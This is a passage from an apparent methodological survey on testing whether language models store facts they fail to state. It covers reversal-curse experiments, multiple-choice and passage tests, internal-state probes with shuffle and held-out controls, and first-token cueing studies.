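The test can also miss facts. A model may continue the paragraph sensibly without mentioning Paterson, which is why the researchers added the contextual question. It may also have learned the fact from a text very different from Wikipedia. Such misses seem to be rare for facts that the model can state, since fewer than 0.5 percent of facts were known without thinking but not encoded. That figure can't include facts that the model stores but doesn't produce in any of the tests.

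### Asking the question in reverse

A reversed question swaps the part of a fact that is given with the part the model must supply, so a memorised sentence no longer helps. Success is therefore good evidence that the model has more than a familiar string of words. Failure is much harder to interpret, as research since 2023 has shown.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on facts about invented people, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, always with the name and description in the same order. When questions followed the training order, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name for 96.7 percent of description-first facts and the right description for 50.0 percent of name-first facts. The second figure is lower partly because a description is harder to match exactly. When questions reversed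 the order, accuracy was 0.1 percent for description-first facts and 0.0 percent for name-first facts. Given the description from a name-first fact, the model also assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name.

More sampling would not have helped, because the model did not give the right name a detectably higher probability than other names. The failure was not one of logic either, since models could reverse a fact written in the prompt.

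Berglund and colleagues then tested GPT-4 on real celebrities and their parents. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, yielding 1,573 parent-child pairs. Given the parent, it named the celebrity in only 33 percent of these pairs, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Pfeiffer's son. The researchers call this result tentative because they could not see GPT-4's training data and its developer may have trained it to avoid revealing information about individuals.

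*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) narrowed down the cause by training small models from scratch on invented family trees. After reading that A is the father of B, a model could often work out who the son of A is, with accuracy above 95 percent under favourable training conditions. That question uses the inverse relation but keeps the names in their original order. Performance dropped substantially when the question gave B and asked for A. The models had learned what "father" and "son" imply, so the obstacle was mainly the order in which they had read the names. Training on facts in both orders reduced the problem.

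Even a bigger training set may not state rare facts in both orders. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that the problem persists after training on trillions of tokens because some facts appear far more often than others in ordinary text. To address this, they also trained on reversed text, keeping the words within each name in their original order.

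Even when training corrects a model's reverse answers, the model may still store the two directions separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) used a training method that hides parts of a sentence and has the model fill them in. On the invented celebrities, this raised reverse accuracy to 86.4 percent for BERT-Large and 45.0 percent for Gemma 3 4B. Accuracy fell to zero when training never required the model to predict the name that the reverse question asked for. Measurements inside the models were also more consistent with two separate entries than with a single fact that can be read from either end, though the researchers looked only for simple, linear connections between the two. A model that fails a reverse question may therefore have stored the fact in only one direction.

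The reverse question also has to be valid. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two ends of a statement doesn't always give a valid inverse. For example, many films may have premiered at the same festival, so "Which film premiered there?" has no single answer. Calderon and colleagues fix a question like this by adding the director's name. It then has one answer, but a model may be able to find it from the director alone, without knowing anything about the festival.

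### Offering the answer among alternatives

A multiple-choice question tests whether the model can recognize the answer without having to produce it. If the model chooses correctly but fails the same question without options, this suggests that it has some relevant information it didn't use.

Calderon and colleagues found that nearly all their models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had no answer options to choose from. With options, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. They conclude that the models have the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

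The result doesn't fully support the conclusion. When "Love and Money" is among the options, the model can start from the band and check whether Paterson belongs to it, which is the direction in which it learned the fact. A model that stored the fact only in that direction could pass the reverse multiple-choice question, so the test can't distinguish a reverse association that the model fails to recall from one it never stored. The test does show that the model has some usable information about the pair.

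The options can also help a model guess the answer. In the published example, one option for the reverse question is "Friends Again", but the question already says that the founders left that band. Ruling it out raises the chance of a correct guess from 25 percent to 33 percent. For the direct question, two of the three wrong options are former members of Friends Again, so a model that knows that band's line-up can reject them without having heard of Paterson.

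Even with good options, one correct choice is weak evidence that the model has the answer. A model guessing among four options has a 25 percent chance of passing one test and a 0.25³, or 1.6 percent, chance of passing three independent ones. That is low enough for one fact, but someone who screens 1,000 facts this way should expect about 16 to pass by luck. The tests also have to be independent. If the same four names appear each time and the model consistently favors one of them, it will pass all three tests or fail all three, so its chance of passing is 25 percent again. Changing the wrong options between tests helps prevent this, and shuffling the order guards against a bias toward one position. Calderon and colleagues put the right answer in each position twice over the eight replies, so a model that always chose B would be right only twice and fail.

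### What the models encoded and recalled

Calderon and colleagues ran all ten tests on 13 models: four versions of Gemini 2.5 and 3, five OpenAI models from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5.2, and four sizes of Gemma 3. They assigned each fact to one of five profiles. They use "recall failure" only for encoded facts that the model doesn't know even with thinking. The last three columns give the percentage of facts with each profile.

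| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not required | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

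Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98 percent of the facts and GPT-5 95 percent. Without thinking, Gemini failed to recall 26 percent of all the facts despite encoding them, and GPT-5 34 percent. With thinking, these figures fell to 11 and 12 percent. In the right setting, the two models could therefore write most of the facts they got wrong.

Part of the gap comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. A model with an independent 90 percent chance of passing each test would encode 99 percent of facts but know only 66 percent, even though the tests were equally hard for it. The real tests are not independent, but GPT-5's results show the same effect. Among the facts it encoded, it answered both direct questions correctly for 83 percent and both reverse questions for 74 percent, but all four for only about 65 percent.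 So 17 percent is a better measure than 35 percent of how often GPT-5 fails an ordinary direct question about an encoded fact.

The term "recall failure" is also safest for direct questions, because the passage tests check facts only in that direction. Among the larger models, 40 to 50 percent of the facts that they didn't know without thinking failed on reverse questions alone. If the two directions are stored separately, some of these failures are missing entries rather than failures of recall. At least half of the unknown facts failed a direct question, so the finding still holds, but for fewer facts.

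Calderon and colleagues' figures show that the largest Gemma 3 model both stores more facts than the smallest and recalls a larger share of those it stores. Encoding failures fell from 85 percent in the 1B version to 23 percent in the 27B version, while the share of encoded facts that the model directly recalled rose from about 6 percent to about 47 percent. Calderon and colleagues nevertheless conclude that larger models store more but don't necessarily get better at recalling it. Recall failures do take up a larger share of all facts in the bigger model, but mainly because it has so many more encoded facts to recall.

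Rare facts provide cleaner evidence of a recall problem. The researchers compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with those from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 percent of the rare facts and 99.5 percent of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3 percent of the rare ones and 84.6 percent of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. All the strongest models showed the same pattern. Page visits are only a rough guide to how often a fact occurs in training data, but noise in that measure would tend to hide a difference rather than create one.

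### What thinking restored

Thinking helped most where recall without it was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones. It raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

Calderon and colleagues considered three ways thinking might help. It might make replies more varied, so that a correct one turns up more often by luck. It might also let the model infer the answer from other facts, or help it recall the fact itself. For models that developers had trained to think, they could rule out variety as the main cause, because these models gave the right answer in a larger share of replies to the same question, whereas extra variety would have scattered the replies. By contrast, the three larger Gemma models, which were only prompted to reason step by step and not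 trained to think, became more likely to be right at least once but less likely to be right nearly every time.

Inference is harder to exclude. Models trained to think recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they encoded but didn't know directly, and less than 20 percent of those they didn't encode. Better recall would explain this difference, but so could inference, because a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. The researchers prefer recall because each question concerns a single fact and needs no chain of deductions, which makes their explanation likely but doesn't prove it. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that reasoning raised pass@k on factual questions, with up to 100 samples per question.

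When diagnosing a single failure, we should count an answer the model gives only after thinking as weaker evidence of a stored fact than one it gives without thinking. The evidence is stronger if the model also completes the passage with thinking switched off.

### How much evidence is enough

None of the five tests is conclusive alone, but their weaknesses differ, so a sensible standard is to require success on two tests that don't share the same shortcut. Completing a passage and answering a short paraphrase make a good pair, because the paraphrase doesn't offer the clues or the memorised sentence that could explain success on the passage. A passage and a fair reverse question are a stronger pair, although the model will fail the reverse question for many facts it really has. Multiple choice can add support to either pair, but it shouldn't count as one of the two tests, because it shows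 the model the answer.

On each test, the right answer should make up a majority of the replies, each collected in a fresh conversation. Eight replies were enough for Calderon and colleagues because they averaged over 2,150 facts, so errors on individual facts largely cancelled out. Eight are too few to judge a single fact, because a model that is right only 40 percent of the time will still answer correctly in a majority of eight replies about 17 percent of the time. With 40 replies, this falls to about 7 percent.

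The investigator should choose the prompts, the number of replies and the acceptable answers before starting, and run the same prompts on a few similar facts with different answers. If the model also names Bobby Paterson as the bassist of other Glasgow bands, his name is a default guess. If it names him only for Love and Money, and does so most of the time in both tests, it very probably has the fact, and the original error needs an explanation other than ignorance.

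If the model fails every test, the result should be recorded as "no evidence that the model has the answer". The model may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but none of these prompts could bring it out.

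## Testing from internal states whether the model has the answer

If a model fails every test based on its replies, a researcher who has its weights can still examine its internal states. The usual method, used in the bus example, is to have a probe score the model's state after the model reads each candidate answer. The model never has to produce the right answer, but the researcher needs good reason to think that the scores depend on what the model knows.

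### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A single score means little without the scores of rival answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore pair each correct candidate with each incorrect one, and define a model's knowledge of a question as

*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

Knowledge is perfect when *K* = 1. The full definition averages *K* over all wordings of the question, though the experiments used only one.

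The example below uses invented scores for seven candidate answers to the question "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" Three are correct, because George Eliot was the pen name of Mary Ann Evans, who also spelled her name Marian. Pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one gives 3 × 4 = 12 pairs.

| Candidate | Correct? | Output probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Austen | No | 0.40 | 0.30 |
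| George Eliot | Yes | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Charlotte Brontë | No | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Elizabeth Gaskell | No | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Mary Ann Evans | Yes | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| Thomas Hardy | No | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Marian Evans | Yes | 0.01 | 0.45 |

Output probability ranks "George Eliot" above three of the four wrong names, "Mary Ann Evans" above one and "Marian Evans" above none, so *K* = 4/12, or 0.33. The probe score ranks the first two above all four wrong names and "Marian Evans" above all but "Elizabeth Gaskell", so *K* = 11/12, or 0.92. This model would usually answer "Jane Austen", even though the probe ranks the right names almost perfectly from the model's internal states.

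For the real bus question, *K* was 0.375 by output probability and 1 by the probe. With two correct and four incorrect candidates, random scores would rank them perfectly in one of 15 questions on average, so one such case is weak evidence.

### How much the outputs left out

Gekhman and colleagues ran the comparison on three models, with 1,770 test questions for Llama 3 8B, 1,683 for Mistral 7B and 1,735 for Gemma 2 9B. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a performer's record label or a book's author. Each question has only one answer, which is hard to guess. The researchers collected the greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers for each question, and another model graded them. The gold answer was missing from these for 64 percent of questions, so the researchers added it.

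They compared the probe with three scores taken from the output. The first was the probability of the complete answer, and the second was its geometric mean per token, which doesn't penalise long answers. The third was the probability that the model answered yes when asked whether the candidate was correct. The third score was the best of the three in every comparison, but the probe beat it for all four relations in all three models. On average, *K* was 40 percent higher with the probe than with the best output score. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama.

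These gaps are relative, and *K* can't exceed 1, so a gap of 57 percent means that for at least one relation, Gemma's best output score ranked at most 64 percent of pairs correctly. Guessing would rank half of them correctly.

Ties may account for a little of the gap, because the definition counts a tie as a failure. A model that judges most candidates correct can give several of them the same high probability, as Gemma did with "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". Counting that tie as half a success would raise *K* for this score from 0.625 to 0.69. Gekhman and colleagues don't report how common ties were.

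The probe sometimes ranked the correct answer first even when the model never wrote it. For 56 percent of questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. For 9 percent of questions, the probe scored the gold answer above every wrong candidate although it appeared in none of the samples. That share falls to 7.2 percent, or about 125 questions per model, when no other correct answer may appear in the samples and the model must give the gold answer a probability below 1 percent. An answer missing from 1,000 samples probably has less than a 0.3 percent chance of appearing in any one sample, so drawing a few hundred more would seldom have produced it.

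Luck probably doesn't explain most of these cases. The researchers' grading counts for the spouse questions average more than 200 distinct wrong answers per question, and random scores would rank the gold answer above 200 wrong ones only once in 201 tries. But some questions must have had far fewer wrong answers, which makes luck a more likely explanation for them.

By this test, the models do have hidden knowledge, but it explains only a minority of their errors. In the same data, greedy decoding answered 21.2 percent of questions correctly. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7 percent, and adding the correct answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0 percent. For the other 68 percent of questions, the probe gave its highest score to a wrong answer even when the correct one was on the list.

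### What a probe can learn instead

A probe's score may track something that is only correlated with correctness, such as the model's familiarity with the question. If researchers train a probe on a model's ordinary replies, most of the wrong ones come from questions about which the model knows little, so the probe can succeed by recognising unfamiliar questions. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk by training on a right and a wrong answer to each question. Their measure, *K*, also helps because it compares answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty is the same for each.

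Their training data may have introduced a different shortcut. The right answers were greedy replies that exactly matched a database entry, while the wrong ones were sampled at a temperature of 2, which tends to produce odd text. A probe could learn to favour tidy names in the database's style, and the gold answers the researchers added came from the same database. They don't report a test that rules this out.

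The simplest way to check for such shortcuts is to shuffle the "correct" and "incorrect" labels among the training answers and retrain the probe. A state contains thousands of numbers, so even a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of a few thousand examples. But a probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better than guessing on new examples. If it does better, information has leaked between the training and test sets, or the researchers have tried so many layers that one succeeded by luck.

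Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, ran this control on a task in which Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, judged whether conclusions followed from their premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did, but the model answered YES every time. A probe on its internal states still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores above a randomly chosen invalid one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the labels were shuffled at random, at most one shuffle in a thousand scored as high.

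Shuffling shows that the states contain something correlated with correctness, but not what it is. If right answers tend to be longer, for example, a probe can use length, and shuffling breaks the link between length and correctness along with every other.

Gekhman and colleagues tested their probe on new questions about the same four relations it had trained on, so it could have learned what a plausible record label looks like. A stricter test would hold out a whole relation, for example by training the probe on manufacturers, labels and authors and then testing it on questions about spouses. Villuri and colleagues did the equivalent with logical arguments that followed 30 patterns. Their reported AUC comes from testing each pattern with a probe trained on the other 29.

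In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) covered a wider range of tasks, training probes on each of ten datasets and testing them on the others. The probes usually did better than guessing on the other datasets, but they rarely beat a score computed from the output logits alone. When they did, the two datasets mostly called for similar skills, such as answering factual questions. A probe's success on a held-out relation is therefore evidence of hidden knowledge only if the probe also beats the output scores on that relation. If the probe fails, the model may still have the fact, since the probe may have learned a direction that works only for the relations it was trained on.

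A probe can also judge an answer without checking it against the question. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied probes on 12 models and removed the question, so that each model read only its own answer. The probe's verdict changed a great deal for some answers but hardly at all for others, which means that it had not been checking the second group against the question. This second pattern was more common for less popular subjects, on which the models were also less accurate. The probe is therefore least reliable on rare facts, where testers are most likely to need it because these are the facts that models most often encode but fail to recall.

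Crude features of an answer can sometimes predict whether it is correct as well as a probe can. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe chose among four answers to each of 39 questions and picked a correct one 34 times, compared with 23 expected from random choice. A selector that used only features such as the answer's length and whether it contained a final-answer line picked a correct one 35 times. Most of the groups of four included an answer that the grader could not parse, and ruling out that answer was often sufficient to pick a correct one. On another 32 questions, the probe picked a correct answer 27 times and the selector 24 times, a difference too small to show which was better.

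The neatest remedy is to use wrong candidates that no one could rule out without seeing the question. Villuri and colleagues did this with a task in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges a statement of where it ends up. Every wrong position was the right one for some other path, and a probe given only the candidate scored exactly 0.500. When the probe was also given the question, it scored 0.70 on short paths, compared with 0.59 for the model's output. On long paths, which the model could not follow, the probe scored 0.58 and the output 0.54. For factual questions about who someone married, a tester could use other people's spouses as the wrong answers. The method can then also give a convincing negative result, because the probe can't succeed by relying on surface cues in the candidates.

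### Recalling an association or knowing the answer

A probe that passes these controls may still be detecting something other than whether the model has the answer. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored associations, not whether the answer is true. Suppose a model wrongly writes that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. His name and the city occur together so often in training text that the model may reach "Chicago" by the same process that would produce a true fact about him. When it names a birthplace for an obscure person, it has no such association to recall and writes something merely plausible.

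To separate the two kinds of error, they gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. When an answer was wrong, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how far the output probabilities shifted. They classed the error as associated if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

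They then trained probes to separate correct answers from each kind of error. The table gives the AUC of their best probe, which read the state at the last prompt token, and the AUC of the answer's probability.

| Model | Method | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Probe | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 8B | Output probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Mistral 7B | Probe | 0.92 | 0.63 |
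| Mistral 7B | Output probability | 0.89 | 0.46 |

Associated errors were also more common for well-known people, making up 14 percent of Llama's answers about the most popular third of subjects, compared with 1 percent for the least popular. A probe would therefore miss many errors about the people users are most likely to ask about.

Some of the similarity between true answers and associated errors results from the sorting, because Cheang and colleagues selected errors that depended on the person's name. But interventions on other states, which the sorting had not used, gave the same result. The conclusion is still a little too strong, because an AUC of 0.69 is poor but clearly better than guessing, so the states contained some information about truth. The probe also read only the last layer, whereas Orgad and colleagues found that middle and later layers often work best.

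Orgad and colleagues got a more optimistic result by applying their probe to the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the probe's AUC was 0.85 at those tokens and 0.71 at the last token of the reply, compared with 0.75 for the best output score. For Llama 3 8B the gap was smaller, with 0.83 for the probe and 0.79 for the output score.

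These figures are consistent with Cheang and colleagues' findings. A probe at the end of the question, before Mistral had written anything, already reached 0.76, so much of the signal may come from how well the model handles the question. The errors were also of more than one type. In Cheang and colleagues' data, 84 percent of Llama's errors were unassociated, and a probe that detected nearly all of those could have a high overall AUC while missing most of the others.

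Another experiment by Orgad and colleagues is harder to explain by familiarity. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions, including those on which the model usually gave the same wrong answer but sometimes the right one. Some of that rise was bound to happen, since ordinary decoding does badly on questions selected because the model usually gets them wrong. But all 30 answers belong to the same question, so the probe can't choose between them by recognising a familiar subject.

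For the same reason, the challenge applies only partly to *Inside-Out*. Cheang and colleagues probed the model's state before the answer and compared different questions, while Gekhman and colleagues probed it after each candidate answer and compared candidates for the same question. Both findings could be true. A model's state might not reveal that it is about to answer "Chicago" by mistake, yet its states after reading "Chicago" and "Honolulu" might still differ in a way that helps a probe pick the correct answer.

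Cheang and colleagues show that a test is weak when the wrong candidates are easy to rule out. If the wrong candidates for Obama's birthplace are Lisbon and Osaka, "Honolulu" can rank first just because he has strong ties to the city apart from his birth. The list has to include "Chicago," which is also strongly associated with him. Sampling candidates from the model, as Gekhman and colleagues did, tends to supply plausible wrong answers like this, such as "BMW" in their study.

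### Whether the output really lacked the information

How much of a model's knowledge counts as hidden depends on how we measure what its output contains. In the logic test, Qwen3-0.6B always wrote YES, so its replies contained no information about which conclusions were valid. Villuri and colleagues also measured the logit for YES minus the logit for NO. This difference was always positive, which is why the model never wrote NO, but it was usually larger for valid conclusions. Its AUC was 0.887, compared with 0.964 for the probe. Requiring a larger difference before counting an answer as YES raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent without access to internal states. In the 8B version of the model, the gap was smaller, with an AUC of 0.980 for the logit difference and 0.989 for the probe.

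Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. This is a strong objection to studies that compare a probe only with the model's replies. It is weaker against the 40 percent gap, because Gekhman and colleagues also ranked answers by output scores. If a model tends to call every answer correct, its scores all rise but stay in the same order, apart from ties. The objection still gives a reason to expect smaller gaps elsewhere. *Inside-Out* tested no model above 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and in the logic test the gap nearly closed as models got larger.

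### What a tester may claim

A careful tester chooses the candidate answers, the probe and its layer before looking at the case. For a single question, the candidates should include at least 20 plausible wrong answers, among them the one the model keeps giving and others related to the same subject. Random scores would rank the right answer above all 20 wrong ones about 5 percent of the time. That error rate is acceptable for one case but too high for a search through many questions.

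It also helps to change the question while keeping the same candidate answers. For example, the Volvo FH16 is a lorry made by Volvo Trucks. If "Volvo Buses" still scores highest when the question is about the FH16, the probe is responding to the name and not to the B58.

If the right answer scores highest on the original question but not on the changed one, and scores better with the probe than with the output, the tester can conclude that the model's state after reading the right answer contains information that distinguishes that answer from the wrong ones tested, and that the output scores reflect this information less well. The information very probably comes from the weights, since the prompt didn't supply the fact. The result doesn't show that the model had retrieved the right answer while it was writing the wrong one, because the probe was applied only to states that formed after someone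 had supplied the answer.

A probe's result also depends on how a statement is worded. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements with typos, unusual word order and translation, and trained new probes on the altered text. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes had an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple statements before alteration, but the AUC fell as the text became less like what the model would expect to read. They conclude that the knowledge itself depends on familiar phrasing, though heavy typos may also obscure which fact a statement is about. The model may therefore still have a fact even if a probe fails on one wording of it.

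A probe and a passage completion make a good pair because they can mislead for different reasons: the probe may pick out a name because it looks tidy, while the completion may only repeat a memorised sentence. If both succeed, the tester can say with some confidence that the model has the fact. If only the probe succeeds, the tester should record that the model's states distinguish the right answer when someone offers it, which is closer to recognition than to recall.

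## Restoring the answer with a first word or with reasoning

A tester can give the model a little help and see whether it then writes the answer itself, whereas a probe reads the model's state after someone has supplied the whole answer. If the help leaves out part of the answer, the model has to recall or guess the rest. The kind of help that works is also a clue to what went wrong. For example, a model that needs only the first word could evidently finish the answer but didn't start it.

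The test means little if the help contains the answer. On the bus question, a reply that begins with "Volvo" is already correct, because the grader accepted that name. Help can also give an answer away without containing it. Suppose a model has learned that the first five modern Summer Olympics took place in Athens, Paris, St. Louis, London and Stockholm, but not which city hosted in 1900. It has one chance in five of guessing Paris. A hint that the answer starts with "P" leaves only Paris, so the model can then answer correctly without having learned which city hosted in 1900.

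### Supplying the first token

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tests First-Token Cueing, which places the first token of the gold answer at the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue with greedy decoding. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, and the cue removes the first factor. If that was the only small factor, the model should now complete the answer.

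They tested this on 16 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. The English questions came from TriviaQA and from two collections of real search queries, NQ-Open and WebQuestions. The main results exclude questions with single-token answers, about a tenth of the English questions, because the cue would give away the whole answer. The table shows six of the models.

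| Model | Errors without the cue | Errors corrected (%) | Right answers made wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 10,875 of 11,593 | 21.6 | 37.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3,856 of 11,593 | 44.6 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,160 of 12,253 | 44.2 | 12.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,628 of 12,253 | 46.3 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,058 of 12,253 | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4,006 of 12,411 | 44.5 | 4.8 |

Across all 16 models, the cue corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors. The share was below 40 percent only in the three least accurate models, and it did not shrink in the largest ones. The largest models gained fewer points of accuracy, but only because they had fewer errors to correct. The steady share doesn't show that a given fact is as hard for a large model to recall as for a small one, since a large model's errors are mostly on harder questions.

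The model had to get the whole answer right, which is a stricter test than getting the first token right. In a different paper also called *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio (2026) edited final internal states so that the right first token ranked highest, but most full answers were still wrong.

The grader, another model, was probably not too generous to replies that began correctly. One of the researchers checked 200 graded replies from Llama 3.1 8B and disagreed with the grader on 14, of which 13 were correct replies it had marked wrong. The choice of questions may still have inflated the results. Sok and colleagues removed a question only if its main answer was a single token, so the cue could still be a shorter name that the grader accepted, such as "Volvo" for "Volvo Buses".

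They also asked the models the same questions in English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and Korean. The cue raised every model's accuracy in every language, but the gains varied. Llama 3.1 8B gained 27 points in Spanish and 16 in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter. Longer first tokens also brought larger gains on the English benchmarks, so some of the benefit comes from what the cue reveals about the answer.

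### What wrong first tokens rule out

To check whether any opening text would help, for instance by making the model answer more directly, the researchers tested three other openings. A random token lowered accuracy in every model, by 23 points on average. The most probable first token that did not match the gold answer, tested on the two larger Llama models, lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points. The neutral opening "Given the question, my answer is:" changed the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by less than a point.

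So the first token has to be the right one. But this doesn't answer the objection about Paris, because a model that was only guessing would also do worse with a wrong first letter.

For each question, Sok and colleagues took the model's most probable first tokens, enough to cover 95 percent of the probability, and had the model complete an answer from each. In 43 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's errors, at least one of these tokens could begin the gold answer, but the model had started differently. In the other 57 percent, none could. The cue still corrected 40 percent of these errors, while completing every candidate produced an acceptable answer for only 25 percent.

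The researchers take the difference as a sign that the cue brings out answers that were not among the model's own candidates. That is true, but a good guesser would show the same difference, since the letter "P" might suggest Paris even if Paris was not among its first guesses. The researchers reply that cues shared by several answers in the dataset helped at least as much as cues unique to one. This reply is weaker than it looks because they counted answers to every question in the dataset, and dozens of those may begin with "P" even though only one early Olympic host does.

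On average across the models, 7 percent of the wrong answers already began with the gold token. In these answers the model went wrong later, so the cue could change almost nothing.

### The crossed-cue control

Sok and colleagues addressed the objection more directly by comparing the right start with a wrong start that should be just as good a hint. They made this comparison for four models, in five steps.

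1. They kept questions for which none of the model's own candidates could begin the gold answer, and sorted them into seven answer types, such as person, location and date.
2. They paired questions of the same type from the same dataset. A pair might consist of "Which city hosted the 1900 Olympics?" and "Which city hosted the 1908 Olympics?", with the answers Paris and London. Neither question's first token could begin an accepted answer to the other.
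3. They chose pairs in which the model, before any cue, gave the right and wrong starts similar probabilities. In the main results, these differ by a factor of at most 2.7.
4. The model answered each question twice, once from each start. It continued "P" and "L" for 1900, and then "P" and "L" for 1908.
5. They compared how confidently the model continued each start.

Each token is right for one question and wrong for the other, which cancels out any effect the token has regardless of the question. For example, "Leon" is very likely to continue as "Leonardo" whatever the question.

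They measured confidence by entropy, which describes how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i*. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as it spreads across more tokens. The continuation with the lower average entropy counts as more confident. If the model uses the cue only as a hint about spelling, it should continue the right start more confidently in about half of the questions.

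The right start won on 66.7 percent of questions for Llama 3.1 8B, 65.0 percent for Llama 3.1 70B, 64.2 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B and 60.0 percent for Gemma 3 12B. Each figure is based on at least 1,485 questions, so chance can't explain the preference.

The effect is real but modest. Suppose a model always prefers the right start when it recognises it, and is otherwise equally likely to prefer either start. If it recognises the right start in a share *r* of questions, it will prefer the right start in *r* + (1 − *r*)/2 of them. A result of 66.7 percent then implies that the model recognises the right start in only a third of questions, and 60 percent implies a fifth.

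These averages include many questions on which even the right start led to a wrong answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the right start led to an exactly matching answer on 30.1 percent of questions, and choosing the more confident of the two continuations did so on 25.3 percent. Wrong starts almost never led to a correct answer, so when the right start did, the model was more confident in that continuation about 84 percent of the time. That is much better evidence of recognition. However, the model had already answered 15.3 percent of the questions correctly without a cue, presumably usually under another accepted name, so up to half of the successes may not involve an error.

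The model may also prefer the right start without knowing the fact. "Location" covers cities, countries and natural features, so the wrong start for an Olympic question might come from the name of a river. Pairing questions by narrower types lowered the share of pairs that favoured the right starts only from 72 to 69 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, so broad types explain little of the result. But even a wrong start taken from a city, such as "Balt" from Baltimore, may fit no Olympic host. A model that had learned the list of hosts but not the years would then continue more easily from "P". Matching the starts by probability should reduce this problem but may not remove it. The control is good evidence that the model has some information linking the question to the right start, but weaker evidence that it has the particular fact.

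### Why the model doesn't find the start alone

If the model is more confident when it continues from the right start, it might be able to find that start by trying them all. Sok and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on all 13,635 English questions. For each letter and digit, they took the most probable token beginning with that character and had the model complete an answer from it. This gave 36 candidates per question, and at least one was correct for 64.2 percent of questions.

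Greedy decoding had answered 50.0 percent correctly. Choosing the candidate with the highest total probability raised this only to 52.2 percent, less than the 53.0 percent from beam search, an ordinary decoding method that tracks several partial answers at once. Leaving the first token out of the probability lowered accuracy to 45.7 percent.

This is because the model's confidence can separate the right first character from an arbitrary one, but not from the one it already prefers, which the search always includes. On questions the model had begun with the wrong character, its confidence when continuing from the right character exceeded the median for the other 35 characters 83 percent of the time, but exceeded its confidence when continuing from its own wrong start only 40 percent of the time. First-Token Cueing can't repair errors in ordinary use either, because it requires someone to know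 the answer.

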